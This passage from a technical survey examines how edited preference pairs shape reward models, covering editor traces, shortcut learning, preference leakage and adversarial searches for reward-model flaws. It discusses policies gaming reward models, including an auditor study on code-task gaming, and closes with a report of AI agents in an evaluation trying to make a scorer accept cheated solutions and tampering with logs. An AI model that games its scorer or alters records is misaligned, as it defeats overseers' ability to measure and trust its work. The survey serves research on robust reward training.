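| 700 ordinary pairs | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Total | 131.3 | 17.3 |

The response containing the phrase is labeled worse in 131 of these 149 pairs, or 88%. If nothing else predicts the label, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the phrase lowers a response's score by log(131.3/17.3), or about two points.

When the editor's phrase marks the losing response, the reward model learns less about the injected flaw. Once the phrase puts the loser two points behind, the slope of the loss is 0.119 instead of 0.5, so the model learns only about a quarter as much about the flaw from that pair. It may then miss the policy's own mistakes, which don't come with the phrase. A policy that learns to avoid the phrase does no harm, but if edited responses usually win, the harm is more direct because the policy can raise its score by using the phrase.

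A single phrase is easy to overlook. A rule that relies on it, and guesses at random when the phrase doesn't distinguish the two responses, gets only 56% of all pairs and 69% of the edited pairs right. But a reward model can combine many such clues.

### What editors leave behind

Editing can leave several kinds of trace:

- The editor's vocabulary. An editor asked to change one date may also turn every "about" into "approximately".
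- Broken flow around an inserted error. Later sentences may still rely on the original fact, as when "14 × 3 = 44" comes before "42 − 5 = 37".
- A change in length. Dropping a condition shortens a response, and adding filler lengthens it.
- Lost formatting. The editor may return a bulleted list as a plain paragraph.
- Unnatural exaggeration. An editor asked for flattery may call a question about bus times "truly visionary", which few policies would write unprompted.

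Vocabulary is the best-measured of these traces. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a response. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words barely lowered its accuracy, which means much of the signal is in word choice. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another language model had rephrased or translated the responses, so paraphrasing an edited response does not reliably hide its origin.

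The classifier took whole responses as input. Changing a single number adds almost no new vocabulary, but a complete rewrite may add as much as a new response would.

Broken flow can be much harder to see than in the multiplication example. Wu and colleagues injected errors into four-digit multiplications, and the wrong lines looked natural on their own. For 70% of the Qwen model's mistakes, their error-injecting program had a better than 15% chance of producing exactly the same line. The trace was probably the place where the error appeared.

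### Boxed answers and answer headings

The way a developer assembles a dataset can also leave a trace. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, every correct solution has its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong solution has it under the heading "Answer". For example, in a problem about finding the third angle of a triangle with angles of 14° and 90°, the correct solution ends with a boxed 76°, and the wrong one gives 90 under the heading.

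*reWordBench* swapped the two formats and left the answers unchanged. One leading reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. A model that relied only on format would have fallen below 5%, so this one could usually distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But the swap must have changed its preference on at least 22% of the problems.

These problems are part of a test, so a trace of the editing process can make a reward model's score misleading. A model that learned in training to rely on the same formatting would score high because of it, and the developer would mistake the high score for skill in mathematics.

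Tests of hallucination detectors, which flag invented statements, have had a similar problem. *PARALLAX* (2026) measures detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks an invented text above a sound one (0.5 for guessing). The way the tests were built had raised scores by up to 0.43 on four of six widely used datasets, and most established detectors fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for this. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of many such tests, also warns that synthetic errors may reflect how they were made.

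### Lessons from text classification

Researchers found these problems in text classification before they trained reward models on edited pairs. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. The table shows the accuracy of a simple classifier based on word counts.

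| Training data | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| Both | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% |

In the original reviews, the word "horror" was associated with negative opinions. People had no reason to remove it when they rewrote a negative review to be positive, so in the rewritten reviews it was associated with positive opinions. When the training data includes both sets, the two associations cancel, and "horror" no longer predicts a review's sentiment.

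The rewriting left traces that allowed BERT, a pretrained language model, to tell original reviews from rewritten ones with 77.3% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. But rewritten reviews were as often positive as negative, so knowing that a review had been edited did not help predict its sentiment. In a preference dataset where only the rejected responses are edited, such traces can reveal which response is the rejected one.

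Even when each label has the same number of edited texts, the way they were edited can still predict the label. Joshi and He studied sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. An easy way to create a contradiction is to add "not". In the ordinary data, most pairs with a negation were already contradictions, and the edits increased that proportion. On pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, classifiers trained with the edits were 49.6% accurate on one test and 55.7% on another, compared with 57.5% and 63.3% for classifiers trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

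This kind of editing had mixed results overall. Kaushik and colleagues' combined data usually made classifiers more accurate on product reviews and tweets as well. For sentence pairs, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) reports no advantage over ordinary datasets of similar size, and sometimes a loss of robustness. Joshi and He found a benefit only below about 2,000 examples. In one of their comparisons on sentences from another dataset, the edits barely changed BERT's accuracy (59.7% without them and 60.2% with them) but lowered the accuracy of a stronger model, RoBERTa, from 73.8% to 70.0%. Today's reward models are much stronger than either, so they may also have less to gain from a narrow set of edits.

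One response is to make larger edits. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, point out that very small edits often produce odd text or fail. For example, an earlier program tried to make a positive game review negative by changing "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately" in "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast", but the writer still couldn't wait to buy the game. Howard and colleagues instead extract the things a review mentions, such as "film" and "source material", and have a language model adapted to the opposite sentiment write a new sentence that includes them. Adding these looser rewrites to the training data produced better classifiers than adding other automatic edits on almost every test, and better ones than adding human edits on most tests from outside film reviews.

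The lesson doesn't transfer directly to preference pairs. A looser rewrite reads more naturally, but it contains more of the editor's vocabulary and loses the close resemblance that makes a hard negative useful. Howard and colleagues also found that the rewrites still had to be fairly similar to the originals. Looser edits therefore seem safest where edited responses are preferred as often as they are rejected.

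### Evidence from preference training

The closest evidence for preference data concerns whole responses from different models, not edits. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six policies with DPO on pairs about safety, using the same 10,000 prompts each time. They then sent each policy 100 harmful requests and counted the responses that GPT-4o gave its highest rating for harmfulness. The averages over the six policies are:

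| Source of the pairs | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's response preferred to the policy's own | 54% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 26% |
| Best and worst from 11 models, chosen by a reward model | 22% |
| Best and worst of the policy's own, chosen by a reward model | 14% |

In the first row, the policy only has to learn to sound like GPT-4o. The training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and even a linear classifier could separate preferred from rejected responses with almost no overlap. In the third row, the responses also come from different models, but a response's source no longer determines whether it is preferred, and the policies were much safer.

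This fits the idea that policies learned to track a response's source instead of its safety, but poor labels could also explain part of the difference. A reward model checked which responses were better in the last two rows, while nobody checked that GPT-4o's response was the safer one in the first row.

The researchers also tried to remove the obvious clues from a similar dataset, in which the preferred responses came from the original data and the rejected ones from the policy. With one policy, 51% of responses were harmful before any correction, 49% after the researchers matched average lengths, 60% after they removed stray formatting and 53% after they matched relevance. Removing the traces a developer can identify may therefore leave others that are just as effective as shortcuts.

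### Preference leakage

Often one language model makes the edits and another checks them or judges the resulting policy. If the two are related, the judge may favour the editor's style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect when models judge fine-tuned policies. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write responses to 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate student model on each set. The three models then judged the students against each other.

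Their leakage score measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds the average from two judges. A student that wins 60% of comparisons with its teacher as judge and 40% with the other judge has an average of 50%, so the excess is 20% of the average. The score is the mean of this excess for the two students in a comparison. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, it depended on how closely the judge was related to the teacher:

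| Judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 23.6% |
| Another model from the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series by the same company | 2.8% |

Much of the effect may come from Gemini. Scores were between 16% and 28% in every comparison that included Gemini as a teacher, but between −0.1% and 1.7% for GPT-4o against Llama.

The judges were poor at recognising their own students' responses when asked, but a trained BERT classifier identified the student with 82.4% accuracy, so asking a language model whether it can detect a trace is a weak test. Rewriting responses to neutralise their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising their format cut it to 9.8%. In a separate experiment with human-labelled comparisons, however, ordinary paraphrasing slightly increased the judge's bias, from 17.8 to 18.7. Adjusting the judge's scores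 with a separate set of examples reduced the bias to 7.3.

These experiments used language models as judges, not trained reward models, and the students learned directly from the teachers' text. When students learned with DPO from the teachers' preferences instead, the score was only 5.2%. Leakage through a reward model trained on edited pairs could well be small too, and its direction would depend on the labels. If edited responses always lose, the policy moves away from the editor's style, and a judge related to the editor may underrate the policy. The same judge may overrate it if edited responses usually win.

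Reward models have preferences of this kind even without edited data. Malik and colleagues scored eight models' responses to 977 prompts and found that reward models slightly favour responses from the language model they were built on. If that language model also does the editing, a reward model may start out favouring the edited responses. The difficulty filter would then keep more of the pairs in which the edited response is the rejected one, and an initially balanced set might become unbalanced.

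### Detecting reliance on traces

The simplest check is to show a classifier one response, without its prompt or the other response in the pair, and have it predict whether that response was preferred. Researchers have long used this kind of check in text classification. Kaushik and colleagues report that, in a task where pairs of sentences are labeled, a classifier shown only the second sentence was 69.0% accurate on ordinary data, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. They then had people revise sentences so that the same second sentence appeared under different labels, and a classifier trained on the revised pairs did no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues use a linear classifier to run much the same check on preference data.

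A classifier can be highly accurate without relying on traces of the editing. For example, a capable one can reject "14 × 3 = 44" because the arithmetic is wrong whatever the prompt. A classifier that only counts words can't do the multiplication, so high accuracy from it is better evidence of a trace. Developers also need to test the edited pairs separately, since including the 700 ordinary pairs in the phrase example lowers the accuracy from 69% to 56%. Wang and colleagues found the safest policies at moderate levels of separability, so developers shouldn't aim to make the two groups of responses inseparable. This may be because pairs that are very hard to separate often contain little information about safety.

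Another check is to train on one model's edits and test on another's. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this with detectors of false claims in scientific peer reviews. They had a language model edit human-written reviews to insert claims that the reviewed paper didn't support. Detectors trained on one model's insertions worked almost equally well on those of two other models, with F1 changing by 0.01 to 0.02.

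This largely rules out that the detector relies on words particular to one editor, but it could still rely on traces that all the editors share. People wrote the original sentences and language models wrote the altered ones, so a detector could succeed partly by recognising machine-written text. Lin and colleagues' test on authentic reviews is better evidence, because nobody had inserted the errors. A detector trained only on inserted claims found every false claim that experts had marked. However, a detector that flagged every sentence would get the same result, because the figure doesn't count false alarms.

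Developers can also test a finished reward model with edits that add a feature and edits that remove it, like those He and colleagues use to check explanations of a score. They give the editor the exact passages that show the feature and tell it to keep everything else, including errors. The same measurements could reveal a penalty for editing itself. Suppose the feature is worth 1 point and any edit lowers the score by 0.4. Adding the feature then raises the score by 0.6, and removing it lowers the score by 1.4. Half the difference between the two changes gives the feature's value, 1, and their average gives the effect of editing, −0.4. This assumes that the two effects add up and that editing lowers the score equally in both directions. The method is a proposal and has not yet been shown to work on reward models trained with edited pairs.

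### Designs that make traces uninformative

Editors will always leave some trace, so it is more reliable to break the link between the trace and the label. The table shows several designs applied to the phrase example, with the 700 ordinary pairs unchanged. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

| Edited pairs | Phrase only in loser | Phrase only in winner | "Phrase means worse" is right | Best-fitting penalty |
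|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 edited losers | 131 | 17 | 88% | 2.0 |
| 300 edited losers, plus 300 ties between a response and a neutral rewrite | 192 | 78 | 71% | 0.9 |
| 150 edited losers and 150 edited winners | 74 | 74 | 50% | 0 |
| The same, but with the phrase in only 10% of edited winners | 75 | 30 | 71% | 0.9 |
| 300 pairs with both responses edited | 86 | 86 | 50% | 0 |

Ties with neutral rewrites reduce the penalty on the phrase but don't remove it, because the phrase still appears in the edited losers. Adding edited winners removes the penalty completely if they contain the phrase as often as the edited losers do. The best evidence for this design comes from the film reviews, where including edited texts under both labels stopped words like "horror" from predicting the sentiment. For reward models, the benefit is still mostly inferred from such results.

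The usual way to get edited winners is to improve weak responses as well as damage good ones. Crome does this, and Petukhova and Kochmar do it with tutors' replies. Their main comparisons test which edits help, so they don't show how much it helps to have edited responses among both winners and losers.

Improving a response may also leave different traces from damaging one, as in the fourth row. The clearest danger is length. An editor usually improves a response by adding something and damages it by removing something, so the longer response is preferred in both kinds of pair. A model trained on these pairs learns to prefer longer responses, even though edited responses are preferred exactly half the time. A developer can counter this by including improvements that cut filler and corruptions that add false or irrelevant detail.

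An edited response can also be the preferred one in a pair even if the edit didn't improve it. For example, a correct answer that the editor has padded is still better than an off-topic one. Adding flattery to the better response in some pairs and to the worse response in others follows the same principle. These pairs are easy to label, but many may be too easy for the reward model to learn much from.

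Editing both responses, as in the last row, removes the difference between edited and unedited text. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that this works well against differences in vocabulary. When two sets of responses came from the same model with different sampling settings, a classifier could tell them apart at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Double rewriting, as in RATE, has been tested successfully for measuring a reward model's biases, but remains largely untested for making training pairs. It also can't remove a trace that is part of the flaw itself. If an editor rewrites a solution twice and inserts an error only the second time, the break in the argument still distinguishes the two versions, even though they share the editor's vocabulary.

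The remedy for traces tied to the flaw is more variety in the flaws. Chi and Wang reduced the share of the most common errors from their logic templates so that a few patterns would not dominate the 20,000 training examples. They deliberately kept some imbalance because certain errors arise naturally from the rules. Using several editor models would also vary the wording, but not the errors if all the models follow the same instructions. The policy's own mistakes involve no editing, so including them among the losing responses gives the reward model examples that it can't reject by spotting an edit.

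## Which exploits edited pairs remove and which they miss

Edited pairs mainly correct the features they vary, even when no trace left by the editor predicts the label. Their effect on a particular exploit depends on how it relates to the edits in the training set.

| Class | Example | What edited pairs can do |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | The policy pads its answers, and the training set contains padded copies | Train the reward model against it directly |
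| Nearby | The policy praises the user in Spanish, and the training set contains such praise only in English | Help if the training transfers |
| Unlisted | The policy leaves out all punctuation because the reward model happens to score such text highly | Usually nothing until someone notices the problem and writes an edit for it |
| Out of reach | The policy writes a proof with a flaw that no available editor or checker can find, or alters the log that determines its score | Little or nothing |

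An exploit that edited pairs miss can become one they cover. Once a developer notices the missing punctuation, a short program can strip punctuation from good responses to make pairs that cover the exploit. Only experiments can show which exploits belong in the "nearby" class.

### Exploits with a matching edit

Edited pairs work well against the cues they contain. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested reward models on nine kinds of irrelevant cue, including citations, a confident tone and emotional language. For seven of them, a language model rewrote human-labelled pairs, removing the cue from the better response and adding it to the worse one. For the other two, the researchers put a statement of gender or race before the better response. They then counted how many of a reward model's correct choices became wrong. The table compares three versions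 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model, all trained with the same type of loss.

| Training data | Correct choices overturned | Accuracy without the cues | Accuracy with the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Ordinary and OffsetBias pairs | 29.6% | 77.4% | 60.9% |
| Ordinary pairs and pairs built for these cues | 14.4% | 75.9% | 77.7% |

The OffsetBias pairs, whose worse responses contain more general faults, achieved only about a fifth of the reduction that the purpose-built pairs did. Most of the purpose-built pairs seem sound, since two doctoral students who checked 100 of them found the intended cue in 87% and the intended order of quality in 96%.

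In the last row, the reward model is more accurate with the cues than without them. It has probably learned to penalise the cues, much as it did when "Yes, you are right." appeared mostly in rejected responses. If it had only learned to ignore them, its accuracy should be about the same in both cases. The cue was always in the rejected response during training and in the worse response in most of the test, so penalising it would raise accuracy. A penalty is enough to stop a policy from gaining by adding fake citations, but it may also lower the score of an answer with real ones.

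### Pressure on the remaining shortcuts

Removing one shortcut can increase a policy's use of another, even if the reward model's weight on the second shortcut stays the same. Suppose the score is

r = q + 0.5a + 0.5b

where q is quality and a and b are shortcuts. Among the starting policy's responses, the three are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Selection strength is the number of standard deviations by which the selected responses' average score exceeds the overall average. It is about 1.77 for best-of-16 and 2.34 for best-of-64.

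Each feature rises by the selection strength times the feature's weight, divided by the standard deviation of the score. Here that standard deviation is √(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or about 1.22. The table gives the rise per unit of selection strength.

| Score | Rise in q | Rise in a | Rise in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| q + 0.5a + 0.5b | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| q + 0.5b | 0.89 | 0 | 0.45 |
| q | 1 | 0 | 0 |

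With a removed, quality rises more than before, but the use of b also increases by about a tenth. A developer who saw this increase might wrongly conclude that the edited pairs had taught the reward model to value b more.

In reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty β, each feature in this model rises by its weight divided by β. Removing feature a therefore doesn't change the rise in b, and the policy stays closer to its starting point. The policy uses b more only if the developer lowers β until the policy moves as far as before.

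The result is worse if the two shortcuts are negatively correlated, as length and confidence might be, because expressing doubt takes extra words. Let a be length and b confidence, with a correlation of −0.5 in the starting policy's responses. Before the correction, selection raises b by only 0.22 per unit, because favouring long responses also favours hesitant ones. After the correction, it raises b by 0.45, twice as much, while quality rises by 0.89 in both cases.

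The length-penalty experiment of Lamparth and colleagues resembles this case. With the strongest penalty, average length was 170 tokens, down from 204 with no penalty. Stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. They subtracted the penalty from the reward instead of training on edited pairs. Tie pairs might cause a smaller shift, because they teach the reward model to be indifferent to length rather than to penalize it. Pairs that always label the padded copy "worse" can teach a similar penalty.

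The correlation between shortcuts belongs to the policy's responses, so a test of the reward model on fixed pairs may not reveal it. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They construct four starting policies for which the reward model, the correction and every benchmark result are identical. Optimisation nevertheless gives four different outcomes:

- The correction works without side effects.
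- Quality improves, but the use of another shortcut changes.
- The use of another shortcut changes, and quality doesn't improve.
- Quality falls because the correction removed too much.

To distinguish them, a developer has to compare policies optimised before and after the correction, measuring both quality and features the correction did not target. Knowing the true quality of every benchmark response would not help. None of the 30 published correction studies that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reports the full comparison. Twelve found that the resulting policy's quality improved in every setting they reported, but they did not track the other shortcuts.

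It can also be hard to predict whether correcting one shortcut will strengthen or weaken another. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who described a dispute in which they were at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour this kind of flattery, although it would discourage flattery that adds praise. In the training experiment, sycophancy did not change significantly.

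After a correction, a policy may start using new exploits, as it did in Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) suggests how to predict the next one. It covers 14 families of exploits in a small Qwen policy trained on mathematics problems, with language models as judges. Which family spread depended both on how often the judge wrongly accepted it and on how often the policy already produced it. In 5 of the 12 main runs, the family that spread was highest on neither measure. The invented example below combines the two rates in a simple way, by multiplying them.

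| Exploit | Judge accepts it | Policy produces it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| B | 60% | 3% | 1.8% |
| C | 20% | 8% | 1.6% |

B would spread first, even though A fools the judge more often and C is more common. If edited pairs removed B, C would probably spread next. A developer could therefore choose the next edit family by measuring how often each exploit appears and how often it fools the judge, instead of starting with the reward model's largest error.

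Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts in these experiments. The training signal for an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as strong on hard prompts as on easy ones, plausibly because few of the policy's other attempts at a hard prompt succeed. Testing a corrected reward model only on easy prompts could therefore miss the exploitation.

### How new is an "unseen" exploit?

The strength of a transfer claim depends on what was new in the test. The easiest test uses new prompts with familiar edits, as in most of the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. A harder test changes the form of the edit. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) ran this kind of test, though on a correction to a reward model's internal representations rather than on edited pairs. The researchers fitted the correction on inserted safety warnings and endorsements, then tested it on editorial notes that shared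 no vocabulary with those insertions. It repaired most of the preferences the notes had changed, but worked less well on paraphrases from a new rewriter.

Some training on edited text has helped beyond the kinds of edits it used. Paraphrase training helped with transformations such as misleading code comments, Crome helped with rewordings it hadn't targeted, and Master-RM rejected empty responses even though its training data contained none. But these tests used fixed responses, whereas a policy's responses can keep changing during training until one exploits the reward model.

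Results are less encouraging for a planted keyword. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) trained several reward models, including RRM, on preference data biased towards responses containing the word "AI". In test pairs with similar content, all of them favoured the response with the keyword, choosing it in 62.6% to 96.8% of pairs. Reward models trained on other data chose it in 12.9% to 30.3% of pairs.

RRM's result is unsurprising, because shuffling responses between prompts does not correct a preference among responses to the same prompt. An edit that adds or removes "AI" would address that preference directly, but a developer would first have to suspect that the word influences it.

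Another demanding test uses natural responses instead of edited ones. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five reward models on a mixture of ordinary pairs and pairs edited for features such as length and confidence. Average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose by 2.0 points, with individual models changing by −0.8 to +7.1 points. Fine-tuning with RRM's procedure raised the average by 4.2 points.

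The researchers' own method raised accuracy by 8.3 points without retraining the whole reward model. It uses controlled rewrites to find the direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to a feature, then reduces the final score's dependence on that direction. For each new dataset, it uses only the responses and their scores to choose which features to correct. Edited text may therefore be more useful for finding a shortcut than for training the model to ignore it, although the researchers who made this comparison also developed the alternative.

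The strictest test would leave out a whole edit family and then optimise a policy until it found exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) comes close, though instead of edited pairs it uses an auditor model trained to detect reward hacking. The researchers trained auditors on one kind of exploit and measured the effect on other kinds in trained policies.

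| Exploit measured | Before | Auditor trained on another exploit | Auditor trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 72.4% | 42.1% (trained on length) | 39.2% |
| Response length, in tokens | 347 | 178 (trained on sycophancy) | 165 |
| Gaming of code tasks | 61.3% | 48.2% (trained on sycophancy) | 21.4% |

For length and sycophancy, training on the other of the two gave more than 90% of the benefit of training on all three exploits. For code, training on a different exploit gave only a third of the benefit. The auditor's detection scores followed the same pattern. They were 0.75 to 0.77 between sycophancy and length, but 0.55 to 0.62 when code was involved (guessing scores 0.5). Training may transfer well between sycophancy and length partly because removing praise also shortens a response.

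The literature seems to lack an equivalent experiment with edited pairs. A developer could train several reward models, each without one edit family, and compare them with a reward model trained on all the families and another trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. The developer could then optimise a policy against each reward model until true quality fell, and check whether the omitted shortcut returned. The developer would also need to track shortcuts outside all the edit families, to tell whether protection had transferred to the omitted shortcut or the policy had moved to a different one.

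### Searching for failures instead of listing them

Some methods look for shortcuts that people can describe. RewardExplainer, for example, found its six suspect features from only 50 scored pairs. In *BiasScope* (2026), a teacher model examines a judge's wrong choices and its explanations of them. The teacher proposes biases, merges similar ones and removes those already on a list. A developer can turn each remaining description into an edit family.

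Pathmanathan and Huang's method, REFORM, searches for responses that the reward model misjudges, without requiring a description of the shortcut first. It uses the reward model itself to guide the choice of each token.

The search covers only the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model has the lowest loss, because earlier work found that such pairs strongly influence training. On one dataset, the search added 4,253 pairs to the original 42,537, whereas RRM's augmented version contained about 340,000. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on that dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on another. The researchers had to retrain the reward model from scratch, because fine-tuning the existing one on the new pairs alone left it at 51.51% on the second dataset, barely above guessing.

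REFORM found garbled but harmless responses that a list of ordinary flaws might omit. In one example, a user asks how to attack a bank's computers. A refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals scored −1.2, while a response describing such an attack scored 2.1. The refusal is clearly safer, so the new label preferring it is reasonable.

Other labels are less convincing. When a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank, REFORM labels a rambling refusal as better than an answer suggesting dirt and crushed vitamin capsules. The refusal is safer, but in the original data people had preferred a suggestion to use glitter. Another response that REFORM found gives misspelled advice on stealing personal data and scores 6.0. The response labelled as better scores 3.4 but also explains how to steal data, so this pair can teach the reward model to penalise misspelling but not harmful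 advice.

The automated check of these labels compared only how harmful the found and original responses were. It does not show whether a garbled refusal is useful, or whether one harmful response is worse than another. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest collecting another round of human preferences to improve the labels.

The retrained reward models were generally more robust to the four changes used to test them, but capital letters were an exception. Three of the four changes also appear in the published examples of failures found by the search, so the test provides evidence about exploits similar to those the search found, but not clearly about unrelated ones. The PPO experiment stopped early, so it does not show what would happen under prolonged optimisation.

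Adv-RM uses reinforcement learning to conduct a broader search. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacking policy to find responses on which two reward models disagree. If the target model's score, r₁, is above a threshold, the attacker receives

r₁ − λr₂

where r₂ is the second model's score. The threshold is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Below it, the attacker receives a lower reward designed to make it raise r₁ first.

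With λ = 10, a response earns 11 if the target scores it 1 and the second model scores it −1, but −18 if both score it 2. The formula therefore steers the attacker away from responses that both models overrate, including those that exploit a shared shortcut. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such shared errors.

The attacks targeted three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's response above another response that the judges preferred. Four people evaluated 50 pairs per method. The table also shows success rates with language models as judges.

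| Target | Successful according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama, 405 billion parameters | A flaw the search found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish inside a long response |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | Missing punctuation |

So most of the responses found were actually worse. Ordinary training against the same targets, continued well past its best point, produced successful attacks in only 18% to 24% of the human comparisons. Edits that introduce flattery, false facts or irrelevant answers would not normally include the flaws in the last column. Attacks also transferred weakly or not at all between reward models, so a fixed set of edited pairs made for one model may miss the weaknesses of another.

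Checking failures automatically risks rejecting real ones. For Llama-Nemotron, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, but the Llama judge confirmed only 24%. Using that judge as a filter could have discarded many valid training pairs.

To train a better reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each attack with an ordinary response that had an above-average score, and labelled the ordinary response as better without asking people. They added about 1,000 such pairs per round and trained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded, though other attacks might.

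In experiments with 8-billion-parameter models, policies trained with Adv-RM kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward training. RRM was a strong competitor, but its training was less stable. When a larger reward model was used in place of human judgement, Adv-RM raised peak quality only slightly and mainly prevented the later decline. The gain in robustness barely showed on RewardBench, where Adv-RM's score rose from 83.29% to 83.99%.

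Results were best with around 1,000 attack pairs. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that larger sets cause overfitting because the attacks are too similar. The full process used 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

The attacks are complete new responses, so they may differ from the ordinary responses in many ways besides the flaw. A developer could use the search to find a flaw and then make cleaner pairs by editing that flaw into good responses, for example by removing their punctuation. Bukharin and colleagues did not test this combination.

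### Outside the text of one response

Searches such as REFORM and Adv-RM still need some way to tell that a response is bad. Zhou and colleagues distinguish a *judgement bias*, such as preferring a confident tone, from a *judgement error*, in which the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability to recognise the better answer. Correcting an error requires a reliable label, but tie pairs can correct a bias even when nobody knows whether the answer is right, because both versions say the same thing.

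Suppose a policy writes a proof with a subtle gap that the editor, the checker and the human reviewers all miss. Nobody can deliberately make a pair that isolates the gap, and if a developer corrupts the proof in other ways to make pairs, the flawed original becomes the "better" response. Pairs with known errors might still help if they improved the reward model's general reasoning, but the model would have to generalize to an error nobody had identified. In subjects where answers can be checked mechanically, a formal proof checker or a program can help developers label errors they would otherwise miss.

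Other faults appear only across many responses. After training, most of Baldo and colleagues' counselling replies began with "Okay", but a single reply that starts this way may be good. Labelling it worse than the same reply without "Okay" would teach the reward model to penalise the word everywhere, when the problem is repetition. A developer would need to compare sets of responses or add a measure of variety to the reward.

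A judge can also respond to text around the responses. Three of the twelve biases that Zhou and colleagues tested in language-model judges concern the order of the responses, a claim that most people prefer one of them, or a phrase inserted between them. Editing one response doesn't change these cues. A developer can still create training examples by changing the rest of the judge's input and keeping the correct choice fixed.

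No preference pair can protect the scoring process from interference. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation worked for days to make the scorer accept cheated solutions and tried to tamper with logs. Even a perfect reward model gives the wrong score if it reads a falsified record, so developers have to keep the records and the scoring code where the policy can't alter them.
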